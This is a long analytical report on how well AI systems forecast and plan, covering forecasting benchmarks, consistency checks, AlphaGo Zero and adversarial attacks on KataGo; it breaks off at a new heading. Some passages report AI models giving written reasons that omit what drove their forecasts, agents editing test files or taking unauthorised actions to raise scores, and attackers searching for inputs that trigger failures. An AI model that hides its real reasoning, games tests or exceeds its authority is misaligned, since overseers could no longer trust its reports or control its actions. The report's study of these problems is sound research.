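ForecastBench keeps adding questions about events that haven't happened yet, which removes the danger of leaked answers. It draws some from prediction platforms and generates others from data series such as share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, ranks a system by the company Cassi AI first among the AI entries. The accuracy of that system, and of models from xAI and Google DeepMind, is not statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters. If the Cassi system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time. For the other companies' models the figure is 14 to 16 per cent. A test like this can miss a real difference, so the institute is right to call parity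 only "likely".

The institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, and it extrapolates their performance on later questions from how hard those questions appear to be. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim on this ground. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and the institute lists the same problem among its caveats. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

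Parity on prediction-market questions is also weaker evidence of skill because ForecastBench gives entrants the market price with each question. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench data up to 11 August, compared each entrant with that price. Of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard, 442 did worse than the price. None did better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, although the Cassi system and the superforecasters came close. A program that copied the price would therefore have looked like an excellent forecaster. Alur and colleagues point out that the best model in an early ForecastBench study would have improved its score on such questions from 0.109 to 0.096 by copying the price.

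In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The contest runs for about four months, and hundreds of entrants answer questions on subjects such as the price of oil or the spread of an outbreak. According to the Hindustan Times, other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

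That is strong evidence that AI systems now belong in the top group, but much weaker evidence that they are better than the best people, who may not have entered. The top places also depend on luck and on how many systems take part. If 40 bots and 10 people of equal skill competed, a bot would win four times out of five. The cup also rewards entrants for keeping their forecasts close to the truth for as long as possible, which favours a program that can check the news at any hour. Winning under these rules is still a real achievement, because a client who needs current forecasts would value the same thing.

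In direct contests between chosen teams, however, professional forecasters have beaten bots. Metaculus matched a team of its professionals with a team of the best bots in four consecutive quarters, ending with the second quarter of 2025, on questions whose answers nobody knew. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals led every time. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. Chance could not easily explain the lead in three of the four quarters. The professionals were ahead again in spring 2026, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*.

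These results conflict less than they seem to, because the systems faced different opponents. A team of professionals is harder to beat than the typical superforecaster of 2024, and both are harder to beat than the people who sign up for a public contest. The date of the comparison also matters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander extended Metaculus's trend to July and still found the top professionals slightly ahead, with parity about six months away. He added that several people in the field thought this underestimated recent progress. The evidence suggests that leading systems now match individual superforecasters on questions that resolve within months. No test has yet established that they surpass a team of the best people, and forecasts over several years remain almost untested because the contests are so short.

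### Has analysis replaced judgement?

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who doubted AI systems a year ago, now attributes their rise to analysis that would take human forecasters too long. In his newsletter Telling the Future (2026), he argues that people often substitute judgement for this analysis, while a machine can do it and ground nearly every part of a forecast in historical base rates. For one question, an AI system from the startup Preseen read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's electoral board. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has a stake in this explanation, but it can be checked against other evidence.

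If he is right, machines should have caught up first where records are plentiful, and they did. On ForecastBench, AI systems matched superforecasters in May on questions generated from data series, but the first AI system overtook them on market questions only in July's results. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a similar explanation, that market questions more often concern unusual events that call for judgement.

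Systems that do more of this work should also perform better. In a Metaculus survey of 39 bot makers in autumn 2025, 40 per cent of the top 15 winners computed base rates rigorously, compared with 7 per cent of the bottom half. Winners called a language model about 28 times per question and the others about 7 times. These differences fit the expectation, but the makers described their own systems, and the survey compared so many practices that some would correlate with success by chance. Makers who compute base rates rigorously may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain their better results.

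Other findings fit his account less well. Up to mid-2025 the strongest influence on a bot's score was which language model it used, and simple bots built on the newest models reached the top five. Exhaustive research can't explain that, though a better model may also search and count better. Access to recent news is another possible explanation. When Alur and colleagues ran their system on 64 live questions with its search switched off, its Brier score worsened from 0.10 to 0.36, far worse than answering 50 per cent every time. Out-of-date knowledge is a more likely cause of such a large decline than missing base rates. However, they switched off the whole search. Testing de Neufville's idea would require keeping the news and removing only the base rates.

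The analysis also depends on judgement, because a person or a model still has to choose the comparable cases. De Neufville himself lists errors that more research won't necessarily correct, including misapplied probability, overconfidence and missed connections between facts.

Human forecasts still added a good deal to a machine's in 2025, so analysis had not made human judgement redundant. On the 322 harder questions, a weighted average of the AIA Forecaster and the market price, with about two thirds of the weight on the price, scored 0.106, better than either alone. AI systems also help people forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, made their forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI system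 like another professional on the team.

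## Testing forecasts that no human can check

Tournaments grade forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but many important decisions depend on other kinds of question. Suppose a transport minister is considering a toll on her new bridge. A long-range question is whether the bridge will still carry most of the cross-river traffic in 2060, and nobody can grade the answer in time to learn from it. A conditional question is how likely traffic is to fall next year if the government introduces the toll. If the government doesn't introduce it, nobody can grade the forecast. A causal question is whether the toll would make traffic lower than it would have been in the same year without one. That year will happen either with the toll or without it, so nobody can observe the difference.

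### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

Governments often introduce tolls when money is short, and traffic also falls in recessions. A forecaster can therefore be right to expect less traffic in years with a new toll, even if the toll itself deters hardly any drivers.

*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a post by FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, gives a starker example. Its writer asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for the probability of an AI-caused event doing more than $1 billion of damage, with and without a US law pausing the training of the most advanced models before the end of 2026. The model's estimates were about 62 per cent with the law and 8 per cent without it. It put the law's chance of passing at 1.5 per cent. Its stated reason was that only a severe shock could get such a law passed so quickly.

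These figures are possible even if the law has no effect. In an invented example with 20,000 equally likely futures, a shock occurs in 400, and the law passes in half of those. It also passes in 100 of the 19,600 futures without a shock. Damage occurs in 90 per cent of the futures with a shock and 7 per cent of the others, whether or not the law passes. In total, the law passes in 300 futures, or 1.5 per cent. Damage occurs in 187 of those, or 62 per cent, and in 1,545 of the other 19,700, or 8 per cent. A legislator who mistook these forecasts for the law's effects would conclude that it makes damage eight times as likely.

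Separating the futures with a shock from those without one removes the illusion. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system could do this for many background variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. Someone also still has to choose the right variables.

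FutureSearch instead copies human advisers, who give causal advice without drawing up a formal model. It tells its system to imagine being in the room with a decision maker who will choose soon, and to forecast the outcome under each option separately. FutureSearch intends the method for decisions that one person will make soon and cannot easily reverse, with that person supplying the background. The company considers the resulting reasoning as good as a great human adviser's, but the track record it cites is for its underlying forecaster.

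### How well accuracy carries over

About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand the conditional questions. The researchers told Astral Codex Ten that they expect gradual improvement but think current systems are still worse at such questions than top superforecasters. They are preparing a new experiment that should give a better measure within a few months.

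Systems also lose some of the help they have on ordinary questions, because a causal question that can never resolve has no market price to copy. Good Judgment points to the institute's own finding that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

Causal forecasts are easier to grade in a simulation that can be run twice from the same point. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts later turns. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play on. In two small pilots, which the researchers call demonstrations, all nine models seemed to make some use of information about the change. Adding conditional wording without a real change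 barely affected Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy, so the wording alone doesn't explain the response.

*CivWorldBench* (2026) tests models in 475 Freeciv worlds and reports that their rankings on ordinary forecasting do not consistently match their rankings on questions about interventions. This is a good reason not to infer causal skill from the results of forecasting tournaments, although findings from a game with fixed rules may not apply to real politics.

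Accuracy in these games also declines with distance. The nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent every time. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion analysis cited by Lee and colleagues, examines forecasts of each civilisation's treasury. The forecasts included a value that the treasury was given a one-in-ten chance of falling below. At the longest distances, the treasury fell below that value about half the time. War or conquest often ends trends that looked steady at turn 60, and confident extrapolations of those trends are then badly wrong.

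There is less evidence from the real world. Astral Codex Ten mentions a study of 25-year forecasts, but the forecasters were human. It also reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. This summer, for example, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics this year. For forecasts of AI progress, adjusting slightly from a base rate has apparently done worse than reasoning from a broad principle, such as the regular improvement of models with more computing power. These underestimates may amount to one large error rather than several independent ones, since advances in AI tend to come together. But the base-rate method also wins forecasting tournaments, and developers have built it into their systems.

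### Turning inconsistent forecasts into a sure loss

When nobody can tell whether a forecast is right, people can still check whether it is consistent with the same model's other forecasts. A model that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. Otherwise, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such tests for systems whose individual decisions people cannot judge.

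A forecaster whose estimates break the rules of probability can lose money on bets whatever the outcome. Suppose she is willing to buy or sell, at her stated probability, a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who puts both main American parties at 60 per cent to win the same presidential election. A trader can sell her a ticket on each party for a total of $1.20. At most one ticket pays out, so she loses at least 20 cents whoever wins.

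The same thing can happen with conditional forecasts, where the error is harder to see. Suppose she gives a carbon tax a 50 per cent chance of passing, emissions a 60 per cent chance of falling if it passes, and both events together a 40 per cent chance. The last figure should be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. The trader makes three bets at her own prices:

- He sells her a $1 ticket on both events for 40 cents.
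- He buys a $1 ticket on emissions falling for 60 cents, with a refund if the tax doesn't pass.
- He buys a ticket that pays 60 cents if the tax passes, for 30 cents.

| Trader's gain in cents | Both events | Conditional | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax passes, emissions fall | −60 | +40 | +30 | +10 |
| Tax passes, emissions don't fall | +40 | −60 | +30 | +10 |
| Tax doesn't pass | +40 | 0 | −30 | +10 |

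Her sure loss of 10 cents equals the gap between 40 and 30 per cent. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee against an automated market maker. If a forecaster gives an event probability *a* and its opposite probability *b*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

If a forecaster gives an event a 50 per cent chance of happening and a 60 per cent chance of not happening, its inconsistency score is 0.01, the level at which it fails the check. Probabilities of 89 and 1 per cent also miss the correct total of 100 by 10 points, but their score is 0.057 because errors near certainty raise the score more.

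### What consistency checks have found

Fluri and colleagues asked two OpenAI models for forecasts that should have obeyed simple rules. The table shows how often each model broke a rule badly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the instruction |
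|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Conditional forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 was more consistent than its predecessor, but much less so on the hardest rule. The instruction fixed the problem it targeted but did not help with the others.

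The method also works on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a position with no pawns and no castling rights does not change who should win, as any beginner can verify. Yet Fluri and colleagues found positions where doing so changed the program's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69 per cent. Such failures were rare, and more search reduced them only slowly. Examining eight times as many positions per move cut them by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

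Consistency would be a useful substitute for accuracy if more consistent models were also more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ten consistency rules on models from 2024. On questions from prediction platforms, violations of the rule in the carbon tax example had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, so the less consistent models were also less accurate. On questions drawn from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were much lower, at 0.60 and −0.36 respectively. Part of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate, so a high correlation across models doesn't show that making one model more consistent would make it more accurate.

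Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. The answers became more consistent on the rules the program used, but neither their consistency on other rules nor the accuracy of the forecasts reliably improved. A forecaster who knows nothing about the world can pass several of the consistency checks by answering 50 per cent to every question.

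A perfectly consistent forecaster can also be less accurate than an inconsistent one. A forecaster might give a bridge a 90 per cent chance of opening on time and a 10 per cent chance of opening late. No trader can guarantee a profit by betting against her, because her probabilities add up to 100 per cent. But if the true chance of opening on time is 40 per cent, her expected Brier penalty is about twice that of a forecaster who says 40 and 50 per cent, who fails the consistency check because those add up to only 90.

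### Whether written reasons reveal the source of a forecast

An examiner might instead read the forecaster's reasons. But the written reasons may not be what led to the forecast, and Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that this mismatch is especially hard to detect because nobody knows the outcome yet.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that its developers had trained on the outcomes of news questions. Without changing the model, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal values, to estimate whether each answer would prove right.

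On 3,020 forecasts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.4 percentage points for the best probe and 9.3 points for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated 93 per cent confidence, it was right only 70 per cent of the time. The probe was better calibrated but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Two general-purpose models had much larger gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, of 26 and 29 points, so outcome training is unlikely to have caused the overconfidence and may well reduce it.

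Sarfati and colleagues also removed news articles from the model's prompt one at a time. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these (23 per cent), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between attempts at the same question. Some of the 460 shifts may be due to chance, since each forecast averaged only three attempts. The comparison of wording was also crude. But in most of the 107 cases the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast, which is hard to explain if nothing had changed inside the model.

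Another test suggests that the model often reaches its answer before it writes out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, a larger version of the model gave its usual answer to 67 per cent of the questions, with nearly the same confidence. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Some of the researchers work at Goodfire, which develops methods for studying the internals of neural networks, and the company's AI research platform ran the experiments with human feedback, so it would be valuable for an independent group to repeat them.

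The reasons a model gives for a forecast may not be the ones it used, since the reward depends only on whether the answer is right and on the stated confidence. A model that relied on the tone of a press release could write a paragraph about base rates and receive the same reward. If developers also rewarded explanations that readers found convincing, training would favour the invented paragraph whenever readers found it more convincing than the true explanation.

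The study doesn't show that such invention is common. When Sarfati and colleagues planted a false article in the prompt, the model adopted it and openly cited it on 81 per cent of questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5 per cent. The written reasons seem incomplete more often than false. This is still a serious weakness, because an examiner cannot tell from the text which influences are missing.

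### Checks that work on a better forecaster

Reading a forecaster's reasons becomes less useful as the forecaster improves, because the reader has to judge them while knowing less than the forecaster does. Consistency checks avoid this problem because they require only arithmetic. They can prove that a superhuman forecaster has made an error, but passing them is only weak evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

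An examiner can make consistency checks more demanding by searching for failures. Fluri and colleagues used a search algorithm to look for chess positions that exposed large inconsistencies, and it found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Examiners can also ask related questions in separate sessions, so that the model cannot adjust its answers to fit each other. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a product that forecasts both branches of a condition together to keep them coherent. Customers may want coherent forecasts, but producing them together makes agreement between the branches much weaker evidence of understanding. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which allow examiners to compare models now and find out later whether the consistent ones were also accurate.

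Consistency checks need care when a forecast can affect its own outcome, as when builders lose their credit because a system predicted their bankruptcy. In such cases, a forecast of either a high or a low probability could prove accurate if announced. Fluri and colleagues say that their framework doesn't yet handle this problem.

Removing or planting evidence also requires no forecasting skill from the examiner, and it can reveal influences that the written reasons omit. Probes are less dependable on questions about the distant future because they have to be trained on questions with known answers, and there are none yet for 2060. On a set of Al Jazeera questions unlike the training data, the probe's calibration gap rose from 4.4 to 14 percentage points.

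Comparing forecasts with outcomes remains the best test wherever someone can arrange to observe the outcomes. A ministry could introduce tolls on randomly chosen bridges and compare the models' causal forecasts with the results. Researchers already use experiments to test models' forecasts. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites a *Nature* article reporting that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. When nobody can run an experiment on a distant causal question, the available checks can expose some errors but cannot establish that a forecast is accurate.

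## Planning: what game-playing programs and trained agents show

A planner predicts where each possible action would lead and chooses among the results. Human planning is easiest to compare with other kinds in board games, because the rules fix the possible moves and determine the winner.

### How people plan

Suppose an engineer scheduling the construction of a bridge has 12 decisions to make, with three options for each, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible schedules. She can't compare them all, so she sets four subgoals, such as finishing the foundations before the winter floods, and plans for each one separately. Each subgoal involves three decisions and therefore 27 combinations, which makes 108 in total. Even then, she thinks of only two or three candidates for each subgoal and takes the first that is good enough, as Simon's house buyer does.

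This saves a lot of work but rules out some good schedules. A different foundation design might miss the flood deadline but still bring the opening forward by allowing faster work on the deck. She will never consider it, because it fails the first subgoal. Chess players have a similar rule against trading a queen for less valuable pieces. The rule is nearly always right, so people find the exceptions hard to see.

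A planner with unlimited computing power, like the one in the mathematical model AIXI, would not need subgoals. Real programs, like people, have to ignore most possibilities, but they do not have to choose which ones in the same way.

### Search guided by a learned evaluation

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published in 2017. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

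Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position the network hasn't yet evaluated. At every step it takes the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*T* / (1 + *N*).

Here *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far, and *P* is the probability the network gave the move. *N* is the number of earlier simulations that used the move, and *T* is the number that used any move from the same position. The constant *c* sets how much the program explores.

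Suppose an invented position has two moves and *c* is 1. The network gives an ordinary move a probability of 0.9 and an odd-looking move 0.1. After 100 simulations, 90 have followed the ordinary move, with an average evaluation of 0.10, and ten have followed the odd-looking move, with an average of 0.30. The formula gives about 0.20 for the ordinary move and 0.39 for the odd-looking one, so the next simulation follows the odd-looking move. If later simulations give similar results, that move will end up with more simulations than the ordinary one. In serious games, the program plays the move it has tried most.

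Search can therefore correct the network's initial predictions, and training builds the correction into the network. The program plays against itself, without anyone specifying subgoals, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to predict both the moves that search selected and the eventual winner. The improved network then guides a better search.

### Go with and without human games

The first AlphaGo programs combined search with a network that was trained to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through games against itself. One version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and trained without any human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that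 had defeated Lee.

That result makes starting from human games look more harmful than it was, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues tested two of the design changes separately, and each added about 600 Elo points (a 200-point lead means winning 75 per cent of games). The final version of AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points ahead of the version of AlphaGo that played Lee, so the design changes could account for most of the gap.

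AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used some hand-designed descriptions of the board. It had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11.

The most direct test used one network design trained in two ways. One copy learned to predict expert moves from a database of human games, and the other trained itself. After three days, the first copy predicted 60.4 per cent of expert moves correctly, more than any earlier program. It also predicted professionals' moves and results better than the self-trained copy did, but the self-trained copy was beating it within the first day of training. If 60 per cent of experts choose a natural move and 40 per cent choose a stronger one, the best prediction is the natural move,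 so a player who follows the prediction plays the weaker move.

Self-play also rediscovered much human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero found standard corner sequences that professionals use, then switched to variants they hadn't known. It learned ladders only late in training, though human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early. DeepMind applied the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The resulting program, AlphaZero, also trained without human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers found many human chess concepts in its network. Some human concepts evidently describe the game itself, so a system without human limits learns them too.

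### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argues that such cases follow a general pattern. Researchers repeatedly build their own understanding into AI systems, which helps at first, but progress levels off and methods that rely on more computation eventually overtake these systems. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computing. When computing power is fixed, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and the hand-built knowledge tends to get in the way of using it. Sutton would build in only general methods of search and learning.

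Besides chess and Go, he cites computer vision and speech recognition, where statistical methods won a 1970s competition against systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. These cases are striking, but he picked them with hindsight. They also concern which methods perform best, and provide little evidence about which are safe.

Language models come from a general learning method and a huge amount of computation, as Sutton recommends, but they learn mostly from human writing. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "hard" reading of Sutton, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge. The success of language models is poor evidence for the hard reading, since much of their knowledge came from people.

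In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) say that future AI systems should depend less on human knowledge. They argue that an agent that learns from experts' opinions of its actions cannot discover strategies that the experts undervalue. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and people moved past such explanations by testing them against the world. Agents should likewise learn from the measured consequences of their actions. A health assistant could be rewarded for changes in a user's sleep and heart rate instead of for advice that a doctor likes.

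Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error, with software checking each one. But the result of a proof check is as definite as the score in Go. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how wide a range of problems suits search and learning, and Silver and Sutton concede that earlier game-playing agents never progressed to open-ended problems. AlphaGo Zero could practise on millions of games because it had exact rules for simulating them and an exact score at the end, whereas a government that wants to reduce congestion has neither.

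Silver and Sutton propose a second network that selects and combines real-world measurements to suit each user's goal, and adjusts the mixture when the user is dissatisfied. The blogger barisdeniz, in *Experience Is More Than Reward*, objects that they don't explain which measurements should become rewards, or which should prevail when two conflict. The gap is serious because choosing the reward still takes human judgement. If a health assistant can improve a user's sleep only by making the user less active, someone has to decide whether that is an improvement. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now training agents with no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sequoia is an investor, so it has reason to be optimistic. If the agents succeed on problems without exact rules, that would answer much of barisdeniz's objection.

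### Imitators that outplay their teachers

Models trained by imitation can improve on the players they imitate more than these arguments suggest. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of online chess games, using only players rated no higher than a set limit. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on.

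Such a gain appears when the model concentrates on its most probable moves. A model that instead reproduces the mixture of its teachers' moves gets the average of their results, which is never higher than the best of them. To concentrate on the most probable moves, the program raises each move's probability to the power 1/*τ*, where *τ* is called the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

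Suppose 40 per cent of players find the right move in a position, and the rest divide evenly among three different blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model finds the right move 40 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 57 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 almost always. The players' mistakes differ, so no single blunder is as common as the right move. Individual errors cancel in a similar way when forecasters average their estimates. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a temperature close to zero raised the model's average chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position, but most of the gain came from a few positions where it was much larger.

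Lowering the temperature makes play worse when most players share a mistake. If 60 per cent make one particular error and 40 per cent find the right move, a model at a temperature of 0.1 makes the error 98 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a similar problem held back their third model. A player rated 1000 behaves roughly like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. The moves in the third dataset were also less varied, which fits this explanation.

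Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. A system that imitates people can thus outperform each of them and still have the misconceptions they all share. To find new corner sequences, AlphaGo Zero needed feedback that could show when the whole profession was wrong, and it got that feedback from the results of games.

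### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

Outcome training can also leave a strong program with exploitable weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by a method much like AlphaGo Zero's. They trained an opponent entirely on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The opponent needed less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won over 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

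Amateurs beat the opponent at Go, but it beats KataGo by steering the game until a large group of KataGo's stones forms a ring, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture. Human experts have learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Extra search didn't remove the fault, and KataGo still lost 72 per cent of the games when it examined 10 million positions per move.

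A rating measures performance against ordinary opponents. If such a ring arises in one ordinary game in 100,000, the fault will barely affect the rating, but an opponent who knows how to build the ring can exploit it in most games. Self-play may not have exposed the fault because KataGo played only against copies of itself, which were unlikely to try such an unusual strategy.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

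- KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but after further training with 8 per cent of the computation spent on the defence, the attacker won 92 per cent of its games.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, then won 81 per cent of its games at a moderate search setting.
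- They also replaced the network with one of a different design, a vision transformer. The ring attack beat that too.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People see these variations as nearly the same, and a novice can learn to defend against them after a short explanation, but KataGo did not generalise from one to the next even with many examples. Replacing a human procedure with one trained on outcomes can therefore raise average strength and still introduce failures that a competent human would avoid. In Go, such a failure loses a game, but in a system that controls a power grid, a rare failure that someone can trigger deliberately would be a safety problem no matter how well the system performed on average.

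### Learning a machine's plans

People might be more willing to rely on unfamiliar plans if they understood them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach four grandmasters some of AlphaZero's chess ideas. They searched the network's internal values for patterns associated with its plans. They kept the patterns that carried information absent from human games and that another AI program could learn from, then found chess positions to illustrate each one.

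The grandmasters solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint, gives the percentage of puzzles in which each player chose AlphaZero's move. With four puzzles per idea, the first three players had 12 puzzles at each stage and the fourth had 16.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
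|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, so part of the gain may come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second set. Even so, the first player's rise from zero correct answers to five is hard to dismiss.

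One of AlphaZero's plans provokes a small pawn move that makes a later queen sacrifice sound. The sacrifice brings a lasting positional advantage but no immediate win. The grandmaster had chosen a natural developing move and afterwards called AlphaZero's idea clever. The plan breaks the ordinary rule about queens, but someone who knows the rule well can follow why the rule doesn't hold here. In the final stage, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. One player applied a particular idea correctly before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

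The conditions also favoured teaching. The grandmasters are among the best players in the world, and Schut and colleagues had already discarded ideas that another program couldn't learn. The experiment shows that some non-human plans can be taught, but it can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable.

### From board games to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for example by running code or operating websites. It learns to plan both from human text and from training on outcomes, as DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason. Silver and Sutton note that models first learned to use software tools largely from human examples, and that developers have increasingly trained them on the results of running code. The agents of 2025 and 2026 therefore resemble AlphaGo Master more than AlphaGo Zero.

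The lessons from Go apply most directly where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and much of programming. There, training on outcomes can take an agent beyond the human examples it learned from. But a programming score usually only approximates the aim, whereas in Go winning is the whole aim and the rules allow no other way to score. A customer wants software that works, and the tests cover only part of that. An agent with access to the test files could also pass by editing them. To get better scores, agents have taken actions that nobody authorised.

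On open-ended tasks such as negotiating a contract, an agent has no exact simulator in which to try 1,600 continuations, and some mistakes are permanent. The agent therefore has to rely more on what it learned from people, and developers have a reason to limit how far its plans depart from human behaviour. Averaging over many human examples should remove careless errors from these plans but will not remove errors that most negotiators share.

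A weakness like KataGo's is probably worse in language-model agents. In Go, an attacker can make only one legal move at a time, while anyone who can write a message or a web page can give an agent almost any input. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) describes the economist Joshua Gans's work on systems that are excellent on one prompt and confidently wrong on another that differs only slightly. Users can trigger such failures by accident, and attackers can search for them.

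An agent's plans may be no easier to learn from than AlphaZero's, even though the agent writes them out in words. The written reasons may leave out what actually produced the plan, as they did for some of the forecasts that Sarfati and colleagues tested. The grandmasters could also check an unfamiliar plan by playing through the moves on a board, whereas a manager can't test an unfamiliar plan for reorganising a company that way before she has to decide.

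## How search strains human judgement, and limits that keep plans close to human behaviour

A manager who can't test an unfamiliar plan has to rely on her own estimate of how good it is. Errors in her estimates do limited damage when she picks the best of ten plans from her staff. But an AI system could search a million plans and bring her the one she would rate highest. She may badly overrate only a handful, but those are the most likely to get her highest rating.

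### The optimizer's curse

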